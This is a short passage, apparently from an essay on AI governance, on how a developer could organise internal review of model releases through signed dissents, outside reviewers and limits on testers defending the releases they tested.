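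Outside evaluators can add another opinion, but they can't replace a developer's own rule as long as the developer controls the terms of their work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that developers still control those terms.

A developer with a dozen qualified people could reasonably start with signed dissents, two reviewers from outside the drafting group, and a bar on testers defending the release they tested. Testers could still hope to defend the next model, so the company would be accepting some risk of softer findings. As it hires more people, it could extend the bar to later models, starting with the red team's leader, whose wording most influences everyone else's.
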